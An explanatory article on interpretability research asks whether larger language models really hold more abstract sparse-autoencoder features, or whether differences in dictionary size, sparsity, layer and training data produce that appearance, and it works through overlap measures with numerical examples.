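# Do larger language models have more abstract features, or do they get larger dictionaries? Model size and dictionary size in sparse autoencoder studies

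## Sparse autoencoders, and the two things called scale

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each long vector of numbers inside the model as a sum of a few components, called features, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that is active on discussions of neuroscience.

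Several research groups have reported that larger language models have more abstract features, meaning features that fire on an idea across different phrasings or languages. This may well be true, but researchers also choose the size of the autoencoder, and a larger language model usually comes with a larger or differently trained autoencoder. "Scale" can therefore mean the size of the language model or the size of the autoencoder, and a comparison that changes both can't show which of them produced the result.

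### Activations and superposition

A transformer language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. The numbers at any of these points while the model runs are its activations, and the number of entries in the vector at a given point, written *d*, is the activation dimension. For the residual stream, *d* is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens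 of thousands for large ones.

The residual stream has to carry the results of many more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the first 25 blocks together have about 100 times as many.

A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models use these extra directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect by training a tiny network to pass five input properties through two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept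 the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties can share dimensions because they seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. Most concepts are also absent from most tokens of real text, but the researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

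The number of concepts that get a direction depends partly on the size of the network. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model, with *n* properties in the data and a hidden layer of width *m*. Depending on the width and the data, the trained network can represent *m* properties or fewer, so that no directions need to overlap. It can also represent between *m* and *n* properties, with some directions overlapping and some properties left out, or it can represent all *n*. If real models behave roughly like this, a wider model could represent concepts that a narrower one leaves out. This effect of model size would exist regardless of which autoencoder was used to look for it.

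### The autoencoder, with one token going through it

An SAE looks for such directions without knowing them in advance. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder multiplies the activation vector **x** by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). This gives the activity of each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

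The decoder then builds a copy of **x** by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activity:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{v}_F$$

Here **v**₁ is the direction of the first feature, and so on up to the last feature, *F*. The constant vector **b** is the decoder's bias.

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower the loss, averaged over many tokens:

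$$\text{loss on one token} = |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{v}_1| + f_2|\mathbf{v}_2| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{v}_F|\big)$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the squared difference between the activation and its copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with feature activity at a rate set by λ.

In an invented example, the model has *d* = 2, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for California and (−0.6, −0.8) for cookery. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also uses this simplification. Each feature has an encoder bias of −0.2, the decoder has no bias, and λ is 0.1. The token is "Bridge" in a sentence about San Francisco, with activation (1.5, 0.7). The encoder computes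 1.3 for bridges, 0.5 for California and −1.66 for cookery, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The decoder returns (1.3, 0.5). Each coordinate is off by 0.2, so the reconstruction term is 0.08. The penalty is 0.1 × (1.3 + 0.5) = 0.18, and the loss on this token is 0.26.

The dictionary size *F*, which many papers call "width", is the number of features, here 3. The expansion factor is *F*/*d*, here 1.5. L0 is the average number of features active on a token; the count is 2 on this one token.

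Now suppose the dictionary has a fourth feature, "Golden Gate Bridge", that points in the same direction as this activation, and training reduces the bridge and California features to zero on this token. The new feature activates at about 1.46, and the loss falls to about 0.19. One narrower feature has replaced two broader ones, which is a simple form of what researchers call feature splitting, but the language model has not changed.

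Real dictionaries are much larger. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has *d* = 2,304, so an SAE with 16,384 features has an expansion factor of 7.1. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an L0 close to 100 for the standard Gemma Scope SAEs. At that L0, about 0.6% of a 16,384-feature dictionary is active on a typical token.

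Cunningham and colleagues use "feature" in two senses. Network features are the unknown features that they suppose make up the model's activations, and dictionary features are the ones the autoencoder learns. They hope that every network feature has a close match in the dictionary. That can't happen if the model represents more concepts than the dictionary has entries, and it isn't guaranteed even when the dictionary is large enough. In SAE studies, "feature" (or "latent", in some papers) normally means a dictionary feature. So when a study finds more abstract features in a larger model, it has found them in that model's dictionary, and concluding that the model itself has more of them requires a further argument.

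### Transcoders

Some of the evidence on model size comes from relatives of the SAE. An SAE copies its own input; a transcoder, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) defines it, takes the input of an MLP block and approximates the block's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it in nearly the same form as an SAE, with **h** for the MLP's input and **h**′ for its output:

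$$\mathbf{z} = f\left(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\right), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The loss compares the result with **h**′, not **h**. A transcoder's features therefore describe what one block does with its input, while an SAE's features describe what is present at one point in the model.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further. In the design of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The approximation of the MLP output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from all the features up to that point:

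$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\mathbf{W}_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

where **a** holds the feature activities at each layer. According to Hanna and Ameisen, cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser than per-layer ones at the same reconstruction error, but they cost more to train and take more memory to run.

An SAE's dictionary size is the number of features at one layer, whereas Ameisen and colleagues count a cross-layer transcoder's features across all layers. They report 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a transcoder with 10 million features has far fewer than that at any one layer.

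### Model size, and what moves with it

Model size means the parameter count of the language model. Parameter count can't be changed without changing something else about the model, and the Gemma 2 family shows how much else tends to change with it. The figures below are from *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), except for those in the last column, which are calculated by division.

| Model | Activation dimension *d* | Layers | Training tokens | Training method | Expansion factor at *F* = 16,384 |
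|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 26 | 2 trillion | distillation | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 42 | 8 trillion | distillation | 4.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 46 | 13 trillion | from scratch | 3.6 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count goes up about tenfold, the activation dimension only doubles, and the training text grows by a factor of 6.5. The two smaller models were also trained by distillation, meaning they learned to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, while the largest learned from the text directly. A feature that appears only in the 27B model might come from the added parameters, the extra layers or the additional 11 trillion tokens. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a claim that abstraction rises with parameters, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what is inside the 27B model.

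Gemma 3 has the same pattern. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion training tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. Alibaba pre-trained every size of Qwen3 on the same 36 trillion tokens (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*), so the amount of pre-training data doesn't confound comparisons between sizes. Depth still varies among the ordinary (dense) models, from 28 layers at 0.6B to 64 at 32B, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned from larger ones after pre-training, so distillation is again a confound in studies that use the finished chat models.

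### Autoencoder scale

The autoencoder's scale consists of its dictionary size, the number of tokens it trains on and its sparsity, all of which can change while the language model stays the same. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Since all three dictionaries came from the same model's activations, a count of features is not a measurement of the model.

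Autoencoder settings tend to change together. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training lengths of the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B: 4 billion tokens for 16,000 features, 8 billion for dictionaries of 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for 1 million. Comparing the smallest of these with the largest therefore also compares different training lengths. Sparsity can vary even among dictionaries of similar size. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* used hand-picked Gemma Scope transcoders, all with about 16,000 features, and across the first ten layers their average L0 ranged from 70 at layer 7 to 115 at layer 0.

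The compute needed to train an autoencoder also depends on the model it is trained on. Its encoder and decoder each have *F* × *d* weights, so a 16,384-feature SAE has about 75 million weights on Gemma 2 2B and 151 million on the 27B model. Comparing the two models at equal dictionary size therefore doesn't equalize training compute.

Newer releases make it easier to match SAEs across models. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with dictionary sizes of 16,000 and 262,000 for every model, at small, medium and large L0 targets. These are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that nested portions of the dictionary each reconstruct the activations on their own. The smaller portions tend to hold coarse, general-purpose features, and the larger ones tend to add more specific features, so specificity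 varies with size even within a single autoencoder.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used this suite to compare Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, with dictionary size fixed at 16,384 and L0 kept between 10 and 20. It then varied dictionary size and L0 separately on the 27B model to test whether the result depended on either. This is more careful than most comparisons, but the expansion factor still falls as the models get wider, and the 27B was trained on seven times as much text as the 1B.

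Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders for Qwen3 have a similar limit. Each transcoder has 163,840 features, whatever the model. But there is one transcoder per layer, so the total rises from 4.6 million features in the 0.6B model, which has 28 layers, to 6.6 million in the 14B model, which has 40.

### What an abstraction score depends on

Suppose a study reduces abstraction to a number *A*, for example the share of features active on a sentence that are also active on its translation. That number is a function of at least these variables:

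$$A = g(N, M;\; F, L_0, T, \ell, D)$$

*N* is the parameter count, and *M* is everything else about the language model that changes with *N*, such as activation dimension, depth and training data. *F* is dictionary size, L0 is sparsity, *T* is the SAE's training, ℓ is the layer, and *D* is the sample of text on which the researchers compute the score. The difference in *A* between two models shows an effect of parameter count only if all the other variables are equal, or if the researchers have estimated and adjusted for their effects on *A*.

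A comparison between models of different sizes cannot hold everything else fully equal. A dictionary of 16,384 features has half the expansion factor on Gemma 2 27B that it has on the 2B model, so matching the expansion factor requires 32,768 features on the larger model. If the larger model also represents more concepts, neither matching the number of features nor matching the expansion factor gives the two dictionaries an equal chance of covering them. Two SAEs with the same *F* and L0 may also reconstruct their models' activations with quite different accuracy, and matching the accuracy requires changing *F*, L0 or the training. A study therefore has to choose what to match, and its results may depend on that choice.

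Four of these variables can do the most to mimic or hide an effect of model size. Dictionary size alone can shift an abstraction score, because a larger dictionary has room for narrower features. SAE training compute matters because a large dictionary with too little training isn't comparable to a well-trained one of the same size. Reconstruction loss falls fairly regularly as dictionaries and compute grow, and it matters because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct contributes no features to the score. Layer matters because researchers expect abstract features around the middle of a model, and layer 12 is 46% of the way through Gemma 2 2B but only 26% of the way through Gemma 2 27B.

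## Reports that larger models hold more abstract features

The idea that larger models have more abstract features comes mostly from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In May 2024, its researchers described very abstract features in one large model but did not examine a smaller one for comparison. In March 2025, they gave the same texts to two models and found that the larger one shared more of its features across languages. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had already compared seven models of different sizes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), but they studied the models' neurons rather than autoencoder features.

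### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues showed in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a sparse autoencoder could find interpretable features in a very small transformer, with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP block. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features on those neurons' activations. The features they examined most closely each matched a recognizable set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

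Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time, and called the resulting features "highly abstract", meaning that one feature could cover very different presentations of the same idea. Many features respond to a concept in several languages, and many respond to pictures of it, although the researchers trained the autoencoders only on text. Some respond both to an instance of something and to discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and prose about security flaws. There are also features for sarcasm and for errors in code.

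The two studies differ in nearly every respect, not only in model size, so the comparison can't show that Sonnet's size is why it has a feature for sarcasm, which is clearly more abstract than the one-layer model's feature for Arabic script. The largest Sonnet dictionary has 34 million features, 256 times as many as the largest dictionary for the one-layer model. The Sonnet activations came from the middle of the residual stream, while the one-layer model's came from its MLP block. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. A one-layer model has no middle layer. Its only MLP block processes tokens after a single round of attention, and the block's output goes straight into the next-token prediction.

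Sonnet is also a fine-tuned model that accepts images. A text-only model of any size can't have features that respond to images, so this part of the claim doesn't show an effect of model size.

The researchers also checked features differently. For the one-layer model, they calculated how much more likely a set of tokens became when a feature was active. That works for Arabic script, which a simple rule can recognize, but no such rule exists for sarcasm. For Sonnet, they used Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well a feature's description fitted the text on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The one-layer study may therefore describe fewer abstract features partly because the researchers concentrated on features they could verify token by token.

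Templeton and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model, and none of their key results compares models of different sizes. They didn't disclose Sonnet's parameter count. They also didn't estimate what share of Sonnet's features are abstract in this sense, so there is no figure to compare with a smaller model's.

Their own examples show why dictionary size matters. The Golden Gate Bridge and neuroscience features come from the 34-million-feature dictionary, while the features for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure come from the 1-million-feature dictionary. The tourist-attraction feature is more general than the Golden Gate Bridge feature, though both come from the same layer of the same model. Four hand-picked features can't establish a trend, but someone who saw only these might conclude that the larger dictionary came from a model with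 less abstract features.

### The translation experiment

The main quantitative evidence comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They then changed the model's activations to test whether it relied on these features. When they suppressed the antonym features and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the output changed, a threshold that was similar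 in all three languages. When they used features for "hot" from an English prompt in the French and Chinese prompts, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.

So Haiku does use some features regardless of language, at least on this task. This is better evidence than finding the features active on all three prompts, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. But it doesn't show how common such features are. The researchers describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

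To find out how general the pattern was, the researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each paragraph and each translation. For each pair of languages at each layer, they then computed an overlap ratio by dividing the number of features active on both texts by the number active on either. Some features are active on almost any paragraph, so they also computed the ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If translations overlap more than unrelated paragraphs do, some of the features are probably responding to the text's meaning.

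The ratio depended strongly on the layer. Features near the beginning and end of the models were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Lindsey and colleagues connect this with an older hypothesis that early layers convert tokens into concepts and late layers convert concepts back into tokens. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports the same pattern in models whose training text was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, except that the circuits for determiners and prepositions were mostly separate for each language.

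*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) studied models whose language mixtures were all known to the researchers, whereas Haiku's mixture is not public.

Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model that Lindsey and colleagues tested the same way. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. Overlap in these pairs is stronger evidence of features for meaning. English and French share an alphabet and many words, so a feature that detects a particular string of letters could be active on both a paragraph and its translation. That can rarely happen between Chinese and either language.

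Anthropic researchers have described this result in several ways, some stronger than others. In the results section, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku shows "a higher degree of generalization" than the smaller model, and elsewhere in the paper that multilingual features make up an increasing fraction of a model's representations with scale. The best-known figure is from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, which says that the proportion of features Haiku shares between languages is "more than twice" that of a smaller model. The summary doesn't specify the layer or the pair of languages, or whether the figure accounts for the unrelated paragraphs. All of these statements rest on a difference between two models, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

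The measure might pick up something other than meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, returned to it after noticing that the overlap ratio rises as the samples get longer. This could happen because the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text, or because of spurious activations or features that track something unrelated to meaning, such as position in the text.

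To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. Overlap tended to be higher between the last sentences. For unrelated paragraphs, it was higher between the first sentences. Position alone would not produce opposite effects, so the growth with length probably does reflect meaning. This result, which they present as preliminary, makes the overlap ratio more credible as a measure of shared meaning, but it doesn't show whether the gap between Haiku and the smaller model comes from the models or from their transcoders.

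### The smaller model and its transcoder

Lindsey and colleagues don't identify the smaller model in this experiment. It is probably the 18-layer research model from their companion paper, because their acknowledgments list that model and Haiku as the targets of the research. Neither paper gives a parameter count for either model, so how much they differ in size is unknown.

They also don't state the dictionary sizes for this comparison, or whether they matched them. The transcoder for Haiku was presumably the one with 30 million features that they used in the rest of the paper. In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for the largest transcoder on each model:

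| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

If Lindsey and colleagues used the largest transcoder for each model, then dictionary size, sparsity and reconstruction error all changed along with the model. Training length probably changed too, since Ameisen and colleagues trained larger transcoders for more steps.

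The mismatch may be smaller within a single layer, which is where the overlap ratio applies. The 18-layer model has no MLP block in its first layer, so its transcoder covers 17 layers, with about 590,000 features in each. Haiku's transcoder would have the same number per layer if Haiku had 51 layers. If L0 is also a total across layers, L0 per layer would match if Haiku had about 45 layers. Anthropic has not published Haiku's depth, so the dictionaries could be closely matched per layer or quite different.

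It is unclear which way a mismatch would bias the result. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which would lower the overlap. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and features appeared to become less general as the transcoder got larger. A larger transcoder would therefore have lowered Haiku's overlap, and the real difference between the models would be bigger than the measured one.

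But Haiku's transcoder, although larger, fails to reconstruct nearly twice as large a share of its target as the other model's does. If the missing part is mainly rare concepts and details specific to one language, the remaining features will make the model look more general than it is. Errors on two different models aren't strictly comparable, so this is only a possibility.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the generalization they find as a lower bound, because two features that have split apart may still contribute to the same mechanism. This applies to both models, so the results support a comparison between them only if splitting affects both to a similar degree.

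Anthropic may well be able to settle part of this with transcoders it has already trained. Its transcoders for the two models cover a common range of sizes, so it could compute the overlap ratio at several of those sizes and see whether the gap remains when the number of features is equal. A gap of more than twofold seems too large to attribute to the dictionary without evidence, particularly given the result for Chinese, but the experiment did not test this.

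Differences in training data could also confound the comparison, whichever transcoders are used. A model that has seen little Chinese can't have many features that work in both English and Chinese. If Haiku's training included more Chinese text than the smaller model's, its features would probably overlap more across the two languages even if both models had the same number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the result as a link between general representations and a model's capabilities. This is easier to defend than a link with parameter count, since capabilities also depend on training data.

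Two other remarks in these papers concern scale, but neither is backed by a measured comparison between models. Ameisen and colleagues write that Haiku's features are "in many cases richer" than those of the 18-layer model. They present 50 randomly sampled features from assorted layers of each model alongside this remark, but don't score richness. Lindsey and colleagues describe a Haiku feature that helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. It is active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements, and in journal citations, where the volume number and the journal's founding year together determine the year of publication. They suggest that this kind of reuse emerged with model scale, but they describe the feature only in Haiku, which doesn't show that a smaller model lacks one like it.

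### Evidence from single neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary by studying the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the multilingual antonym task this way on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language of the prompt, and tens that encode the concept or the attribute, such as size. The attribute neurons were only in the middle layers, while the language neurons were spread throughout the model, with a large peak at the end. Language-independent units are therefore not just a product of training a transcoder. The study covers only one model, though, so it can't show how the number of these units changes with model size.

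Gurnee and colleagues compared seven models from the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French, across ten categories. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a property from the activations of only *k* neurons. The *k* needed for the classifier to work well shows whether a single neuron tracks the property (*k* = 1) or the model spreads it across many neurons.

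In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many properties spread over combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as its language. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the effect of size varied by property. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, others split into finer-grained properties as the models grew, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

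This comparison controls for training data better than the Anthropic comparisons do, because every Pythia model trained on the same text in the same order. It also applies one list of properties to every model, so a larger model can't score higher merely because the researchers had more features to look through. But the number of neurons still grows with the model. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers with 2,048 MLP neurons each, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 16,384 each, about 43 times as many neurons. With more neurons, a model can have a separate neuron for a property without representing that property any more abstractly.

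The results also measure something other than abstraction. A neuron that tracks French text is dedicated to one property, but that property is specific to a language, so the neuron would count as evidence against abstraction in the translation experiment. The properties that split into finer ones became less general as models grew. Gurnee and colleagues provide early evidence that model size changes how models represent concepts, with abstraction perhaps rising in some cases and falling in others.

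### What changed along with model size

The first row below compares the Sonnet results with those from the earlier one-layer model. Readers often make this comparison, but Templeton and colleagues did not run it as an experiment.

| Report | Language models | Dictionary | Layer and activations | Evidence of abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, beside the one-layer study | One layer, then Claude 3 Sonnet; depth, training text, fine-tuning and image input all changed | From at most 131,000 features to as many as 34 million | From the only MLP block to the middle of the residual stream | Selected examples, with a different method of checking |
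| Lindsey and colleagues, translation overlap | A smaller model, probably the 18-layer one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku; training text not matched as far as the paper states | Sizes not stated for the comparison; L0, reconstruction error and training length probably changed too | Same kind of transcoder, with results at each layer | Overlap ratio, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline |
| Ameisen and colleagues, "richer" features | The 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Up to 10 million and up to 30 million features | Same kind of transcoder, with samples from assorted layers | The researchers' impression |
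| Gurnee and colleagues, sparse probing | Seven Pythia models with the same training text; depth and width changed | None, but the number of neurons rose about 43-fold | MLP neurons | Number of neurons needed to detect a property, which is not a direct measure of abstraction |

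## How abstraction is measured, and how dictionary size moves the measures

Researchers call a feature abstract for different reasons: it fires on both a text and its translation, it fires regardless of wording or script, it fires in many contexts, its label names a general idea, it sits above narrower features in a hierarchy, or switching it on works in new situations. A feature can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a feature for French text is broad but tied to one language, while a feature that fires only on "bridge" and "pont" covers very few words but works across two languages. Whether abstraction rises with model size therefore depends on the measure, and most of the measures also depend on the dictionary.

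### Overlap between translations

The overlap ratio that Lindsey and colleagues used is the easiest measure to analyse. Let *S* be the number of features active on both texts, *a* the number active only on the first and *b* the number active only on the second:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{S}{S+a+b}$$

Suppose a paragraph and its French translation share 20 features, and each has 20 of its own. The ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. Now suppose a larger dictionary, trained on the same model, splits ten of the shared features into English and French versions. Each text still activates 40 features, but they now share only ten, so *S* = 10, *a* = *b* = 30, and the ratio is 10/70, or 0.14. The larger dictionary has reduced the measured abstraction by more than half without any change in the model.

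Splitting a feature by topic doesn't lower *S*. If a general feature for bridges splits into one for suspension bridges and one for stone bridges, a paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge and its translation both activate the suspension-bridge feature, so *S* stays at 20. Two unrelated paragraphs about different kinds of bridge now share one feature fewer, which lowers the baseline and widens the gap between it and the score for translations. A larger dictionary could even raise the ratio. If it adds ten features for rare concepts, all active on both versions of the paragraph, *S* rises to 30 and the ratio becomes 30/70, or 0.43.

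In the only direct test among these studies, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* repeated its overlap measurements on Gemma 3 27B with 262,000 features instead of 16,384. Overlap fell, with all the curves across layers shifting downward but keeping their shape. The study attributes the drop to sparser activation in the larger dictionary. Features splitting by language would also lower the curves, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

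### How much two unrelated texts share

Some overlap occurs by chance. Suppose that every feature has the same probability *p* of being active on a text, independently of the others and of the other text. A given feature is active on both texts with probability *p*² and on at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*². The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is 0.05 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.2.

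Lindsey and colleagues count a feature if it fires anywhere in a paragraph, so *p* depends on L0, dictionary size and the length of the text. If a feature fires on any one token with probability L0/*F*, and tokens are independent, its probability of firing at least once in *n* tokens is 1 − (1 − L0/*F*)ⁿ. Some invented settings show how far the chance level can move:

| Dictionary size *F* | L0 | Tokens in each text | *p* | Chance overlap |
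|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 100 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 16,384 | 200 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 262,144 | 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Doubling L0 has the same effect as doubling the length of the text, and a dictionary 16 times as large nearly removes chance overlap. Real texts are repetitive, so the same features keep firing and *p* rises more slowly with length than it does here. Chance could still account for part of the rise with text length that Jermyn and Gurnee found.

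The formula's estimate can also be far too low, because features don't all fire equally often. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* counted about 22 active features out of 16,384 on the last token of a sentence. If all features were equally likely to fire, chance overlap would be below 0.001. The measured overlap between unrelated English and Russian sentences, averaged over layers, was 0.13. A few very common features are enough to produce this. If five features fired on every sentence and the other 17 were different each time, the overlap would be 5/39, or about 0.13. Some of the common features may respond only to the end of a sentence.

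So the baseline has to come from real unrelated texts, with the same model, dictionary, layer and length. Overlap also depends on the rule for counting a feature as active. When the same study counted features by their highest activity anywhere in the sentence, overlap came close to 1.0 and no longer separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Independent firing can't explain that, because so few features are active per token. The identical marker at the start of every input may switch on a large set of features. The study used only the last token for its main results.

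In the comparison behind the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku generalizes more than a smaller model, more splitting by language would have lowered Haiku's overlap, while denser activation would have raised it for reasons unrelated to meaning. The published figures for the largest transcoders give some reason to doubt that denser activation explains the result. On an average token, about 0.0008% of features are active in Haiku's transcoder and 0.0009% in the 18-layer model's. If the experiment used these transcoders, chance overlap should be similar in both models, unless Haiku's transcoder has more features that fire on almost everything.

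### Changing the script, the wording or the medium

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one to the other exactly. The conversion changes only the alphabet, whereas translation changes the words, the grammar and sometimes the alphabet. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used this to test five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with 65,536 features per dictionary. The models' tokenizer shares no tokens between the two scripts, so a feature that fires on both versions of a sentence can't be tracking particular tokens.

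On Karne's 30 sentences, overlap between the same Serbian sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between an English sentence and its paraphrase fell from 0.63 to 0.48. The largest model is therefore the most abstract by the script test and the least abstract by the raw paraphrase test. Karne suggests that larger models may have finer-grained features that respond to small differences between paraphrases. That seems plausible, though it would mean that a richer set of features can look like a loss of abstraction.

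The paraphrase result also depends on how chance overlap is corrected for. Unrelated English sentences had an overlap of 0.35 in the smallest model and 0.19 in the largest, so using the same number of features in every dictionary did not equalize this baseline. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.28 in both models, which removes the fall with model size. Dividing by it gives 1.8 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest, which turns the fall into a rise. The same four measurements can therefore be read as a fall, no change or a rise. Researchers should choose a correction before seeing the results, and a claim that one model shares "twice as much" as another means little without that choice.

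Even within a single model, overlap depends on what the researcher changes, so scores for different kinds of change can't be compared directly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, average overlap in Gemma 3 27B was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed, 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script, and 0.39 when script, language and wording all changed.

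Pictures are a harder test of abstraction because a photograph of a bridge shares no words with a sentence about one, but researchers can use this test only on models that accept images.

### How widely a feature fires

A simple measure of breadth is activation frequency, the fraction of tokens on which a feature fires. Its average over a whole dictionary is L0/*F*, where *F* is the dictionary size. At an L0 of 100, going from 16,384 features to 262,144 lowers the average from 0.6% to 0.04%. Since L0 and dictionary size fully determine the average, only the spread of frequencies around it could give further information about the model.

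Token entropy is more informative. It measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over different vocabulary items:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

where *q*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits.

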